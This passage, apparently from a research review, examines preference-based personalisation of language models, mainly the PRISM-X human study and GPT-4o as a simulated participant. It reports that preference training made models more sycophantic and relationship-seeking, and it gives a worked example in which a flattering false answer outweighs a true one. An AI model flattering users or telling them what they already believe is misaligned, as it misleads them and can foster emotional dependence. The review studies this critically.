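Each $A$ measures how far a response's reward is above or below a baseline. The shared part compares responses with others in the same group, while the personal part also uses a running average and spread of the user's past rewards. This keeps a user's large rewards from automatically outweighing accuracy. The paper reports better personalisation on three sets of agent tasks, with factual and logical quality maintained.

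A weighted sum still allows a strong personal preference to outweigh accuracy. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for shared quality and 0.3 for personal preference, and a true answer scores 1 on quality while a flattering false one scores −1. If their personal scores are −1 and 1, the true answer wins by 0.4 to −0.4. If the personal scores are −3 and 3, the false answer wins by 0.2 to −0.2. Requirements that no user should be able to override would need a hard limit, such as rejecting any response that fails a safety check.

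Limiting divergence from the reference policy protects more broadly but less selectively. In the earlier example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would keep the correct answer's probability at 91 per cent instead of 49, but it would weaken the policy's adaptation to a genuine style preference just as much. CORE's training includes a KL penalty, but the main ablations remove other components, so they don't show how much the penalty contributes to consistency. A larger $\beta$ for factual and safety prompts would avoid some of this trade-off if the system can recognise those prompts.

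## Do people prefer the policy trained on their own preferences?

The human tests of FSPO and PReF couldn't separate the effect of personalisation from that of generally better responses. For their PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues invited back people who had rated responses for the PRISM dataset. To separate the two effects, they included a policy trained on everyone's preferences.

### The experiment

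In September 2025, 530 of the original 1,500 participants returned, about two years after giving their first ratings. They came from 52 countries, though most were White and many lived in Britain or the United States. Each compared four models without knowing which was which.

- The *base model* was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on general preferences.
- The *pooled model* was the base model after ordinary DPO on the PRISM participants' comparisons.
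- The *personalised model* was the base model after P-DPO on the same data. It used each participant's own embedding, a mixture of ten shared components.
- The *prompted model* had no extra training but received a description of the participant. There were four versions, assigned at random. They used either the 8B model or a 70B one, and either demographics alone or demographics with the participant's stated preferences and a summary of past choices by GPT-4o.

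Participants completed four trials, one each on a topic of their choice, something important to them, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The original study hadn't covered emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four models' responses side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Finally, they stated the most they would pay, up to $10, for a hypothetical weekly subscription to each model.

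### How much of the gain is personal?

The last three columns compare each model with the base model, after adjusting for technical errors.

| Model | Favourite first response | Odds of ranking first | Rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

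People clearly preferred both trained models to the base model, but the personalised model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. The pooled model, trained on other people's preferences as well as the participant's own, achieved about three quarters of the personalised model's advantage over the base model. Contradictory preferences in the pooled data did not make the model worse for everybody.

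A gap of 1.46 points is small compared with the standard deviation of the ratings, which was about 22 points after allowing for the model, the topic and the person. Based on the full rankings, a participant would place the personalised model above the pooled one an estimated 51 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 53). The difference in first-response choices was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

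Technical errors add to the uncertainty. About 6.7 per cent of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, and the pooled model had the most errors. The 1.46-point gap comes from a regression that adjusts for them. Dropping every trial with an error reduces the gap to 0.68 points, and dropping every participant who saw one reduces it to 0.41.

Even the remaining gap may not be entirely due to personalisation, since P-DPO's extra trainable vectors might improve responses for anybody. Kirk and colleagues didn't give any participants another person's embedding, which would have tested this.

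Participants couldn't readily recognise personalisation either. When they picked which first response felt most personalised, the pooled model's odds of being picked were 1.51 times the base model's, although neither model had any information about them. The prompted model's odds were 0.80 times the base model's, although it had their details. In 79.4 per cent of trials, the response that felt most personalised was also the one they liked best. Asking people whether a model seems personalised may therefore mostly measure whether they like it.

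### Why did the prompted model do badly?

The prompted model wrote the shortest answers, although the instructions for all four models set the same limit of around 50 words. First responses averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the base model and 355 for the two trained models. In Kirk and colleagues' analysis, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a response by 1.57.

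At that rate, writing 44 fewer characters than the base model would lower the prompted model's odds to 0.82 times the base model's. The observed ratio was 0.80, so length could account for nearly all of the difference. When the researchers controlled for length, the ratio rose to 0.98. After the full conversation, people still rated the prompted model 1.96 points lower than the base model.

Model size also affected the result. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the four prompted versions as minimal, but averaging their regression estimates of participants' ratings over the four topics gives about 59 for the base model, 58 for the 8B prompted versions and 52 for the 70B ones. Describing the user to the same 8B model made little difference, so most of the prompted model's deficit comes from the 70B versions, which changed the underlying model as well as the prompt.

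This result is evidence against only these prompts, which the researchers hadn't optimised. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest commercial models.

The personalised model took less compute to run than the prompted one, because its embedding takes the space of ten tokens, while the demographic description averaged 175 and the version with the summary averaged 581. None of the prompted versions matched its average rating of 65. But these token counts don't include the compute used in training, and the pooled model achieved most of the same improvement with no tokens about the user.

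### What else did training change?

Preference training made the models more *sycophantic* (agreeing too readily and flattering the user) and more *relationship-seeking* (behaving more like a friend than a tool). It also made their answers longer and more specific. GPT-5.4 scored these traits from 1 to 10. It gave similar scores when it repeated the task, but this consistency doesn't show that people would agree with it.

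The table combines two of Kirk and colleagues' estimates. The first column of figures compares the two trained models with the other two. The second shows how much higher participants rated a conversation when it had more of one feature and the others stayed the same. Multiplying the two figures roughly estimates how much each feature contributed to the higher ratings.

| Feature | Change with training | Associated rise in rating | Product |
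|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 per point | 2.2 |
| Length of all responses | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 per point | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 per point | 0.7 |

The products add up to about 6 points, most of the 6.9-point difference between the average ratings of the trained and untrained models. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for 1.8 points. These are correlations, so making a model more flattering might not raise its ratings by that amount, but they suggest that part of the gain comes from behaviour users might not want if they noticed it.

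Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward such behaviour in a short test even if it harms them later, for example by encouraging emotional dependence. Their participants judged each conversation after a few minutes, so the experiment can't measure such harm. Further training on the new judgments could strengthen the same traits again.

Controlling for length reduced the trained models' advantages over the base model but did not remove all of them.

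| Measure | Personalised | With length control | Pooled | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite first response | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating | +5.78 | +3.26 | +4.33 | +2.54 |

Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining advantage as a sign that individual training does more than lengthen responses. But the pooled model also kept an advantage on two of the three measures, so comparing the two models directly is more informative. Controlling for length halves the gap between them in ratings and eliminates it in rankings, but the gap in first-response choices stays about the same.

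The first responses are the better evidence, because their length can't depend on how much the participant liked the conversation. Later in the conversation, people may talk longer to a model they prefer, so controlling for length could remove some of the real difference. Some people may also want longer answers, and a model that learns this serves them better.

### Which information would people let a model use?

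Participants also rated six ways of learning about them on usefulness, comfort and control. Averaged over these three criteria, the scores out of 100 were 76 for their own stated preferences, 73 for their ratings of responses, 64 for chat history, 61 for demographics, 50 for psychological characteristics and 36 for physical reactions recorded by a camera.

P-DPO therefore learns from a source that people find acceptable. Chat history takes less effort to supply, and participants saw that it was useful, but they were less comfortable with it and felt they had less control.

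### Can a language model stand in for the participants?

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the four conversations the participant had held and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the assigned topic and then ranked the models.

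GPT-4o's simulated scores for the models correlated strongly with the human scores, at 0.99 when it read the human conversations and 0.98 when it chatted with the models itself. But these correlations cover only four models, two of which were nearly tied. GPT-4o ranked all four in the same order as people did after its own conversations, but it reversed the personalised and pooled models when it read the human conversations.

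Its predictions for individuals were much worse. The table gives the share of trials in which each method identified the participant's top choice, and *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

| Prediction | Top choice matched | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |
| The overall human ranking, used for everyone | About 31% | About 0.18 |
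| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The second row is a calculation from the win probabilities that Kirk and colleagues fitted to the human rankings. It assumes that every participant ranks the models from personalised to pooled to base to prompted. GPT-4o did about as well as this on top choices and worse on full rankings when it held its own conversations. It therefore showed little knowledge of how one participant differed from another, even though it had their profile. (It didn't know the overall human ranking in advance, so this is a test of individual prediction, not of everything a simulator might be useful for.)

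The last row compares participants' ratings with their own rankings from the same trial. This level of agreement is probably too high a target for a simulator, since people might agree with themselves less on another day, but the gap is still large.

One reason for the poor predictions is that GPT-4o favoured whichever model came first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last model best in 7.2 per cent, while people ranked each of the four positions best in 23 to 29 per cent. The researchers randomised the order, which balances this bias across the models, but the bias still adds errors to individual rankings. Judging every pair in both orders, as Shen and colleagues did with their personas, reduces the bias.

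GPT-4o's conversations also differed from those of real participants. It favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while they raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. Its messages were more polished and more alike, and its sycophancy averaged 3.41 on the same ten-point scale, against 1.18 for the human participants. Giving it the participant's actual opening prompt did not make its rankings more accurate.

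When users became more sycophantic, the models' next response tended to be more sycophantic if the users were human and less sycophantic if they were simulated. A simulation could therefore miss escalating sycophancy that occurs with real people.

### What this means for results from simulated judges

Simulated judges can still detect large differences in average quality. They are less reliable when two methods perform similarly, or when they must assess whether a response suits a particular person. With GPT-4o as the judge, P-DPO had earlier beaten ordinary DPO in 62 to 66 per cent of comparisons on PRISM. In the human rankings in PRISM-X, it won 51 per cent. The two tests also differ in other ways, including the base model and the treatment of ties, so the change of judge may not explain the whole drop.

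Experiments with a preference fixed in advance, such as always choosing the shorter summary, are less affected by this problem. They can show that a method learns a preference when one exists, but not that real people have equally strong and consistent preferences, or that a few choices would reveal them.

GPT-4o isn't the only model with this problem. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a test of 45 models in which even the strong ones didn't simulate groups of people reliably. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language model judges tried to predict whether people would like parts of a personalised research report, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and newer simulators may do better, particularly if developers train them on human behaviour.

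Simulated users can also distort results that don't depend on taste. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with real American users of software agents. On tasks where the agents always failed with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with real ones. On tasks where they succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with real ones. Simulation made hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy, so a single correction to the average would not fix both errors.

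### Would another test show a larger benefit?

PRISM-X tested one method on one small model, so it doesn't settle how much people can gain from personalisation. A stronger model might make better use of what it knows about a user. But it might also write responses that suit most people without that knowledge, leaving less to gain. The poor ratings of the 70B prompted versions show only that using a larger model didn't guarantee success in this experiment.

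The shortage of data is a more convincing explanation. PRISM has far fewer comparisons per person than Li and colleagues' summary experiment. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in how PRISM participants weigh features of a response, such as its length. But the estimates for any one person were poorly reproducible, and personal information improved predicted rankings only slightly on average. This suggests that people differ in ways a policy could use, but that short histories are not enough to estimate those differences accurately. An experiment that varied the number of comparisons per person would show how many a policy needs.

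The age of the data seems less important. When participants reread the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92 per cent agreed that it still represented their preferences. Their habits had changed more, with the share using language models daily rising from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. Someone can keep their general principles while changing their mind about particular responses, so some of the old choices may have misled the personalised model. The pooled model learned from the same choices, but averaging over many people would hide changes in different directions.

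Finally, people may want much the same thing from many answers. If so, the personalised model should outperform the pooled one by more on topics that divide people. The next table shows each model's rating relative to the base model for each topic, calculated from Kirk and colleagues' regression.

| Topic | Pooled | Personalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's choice | 3.99 | 3.74 | −0.25 |
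| Emotional wellbeing | 3.70 | 5.27 | 1.57 |
| Something important to the participant | 4.88 | 6.69 | 1.81 |
| Controversial subject | 4.73 | 7.46 | 2.73 |

The differences increase as expected, from nothing on freely chosen topics to almost three points on controversial ones. But each has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Kirk and colleagues found no significant variation between topics, so the pattern could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the benefit is largest on political and moral questions, where a policy that has learned to please the user may also be most likely to tell them what they already believe.
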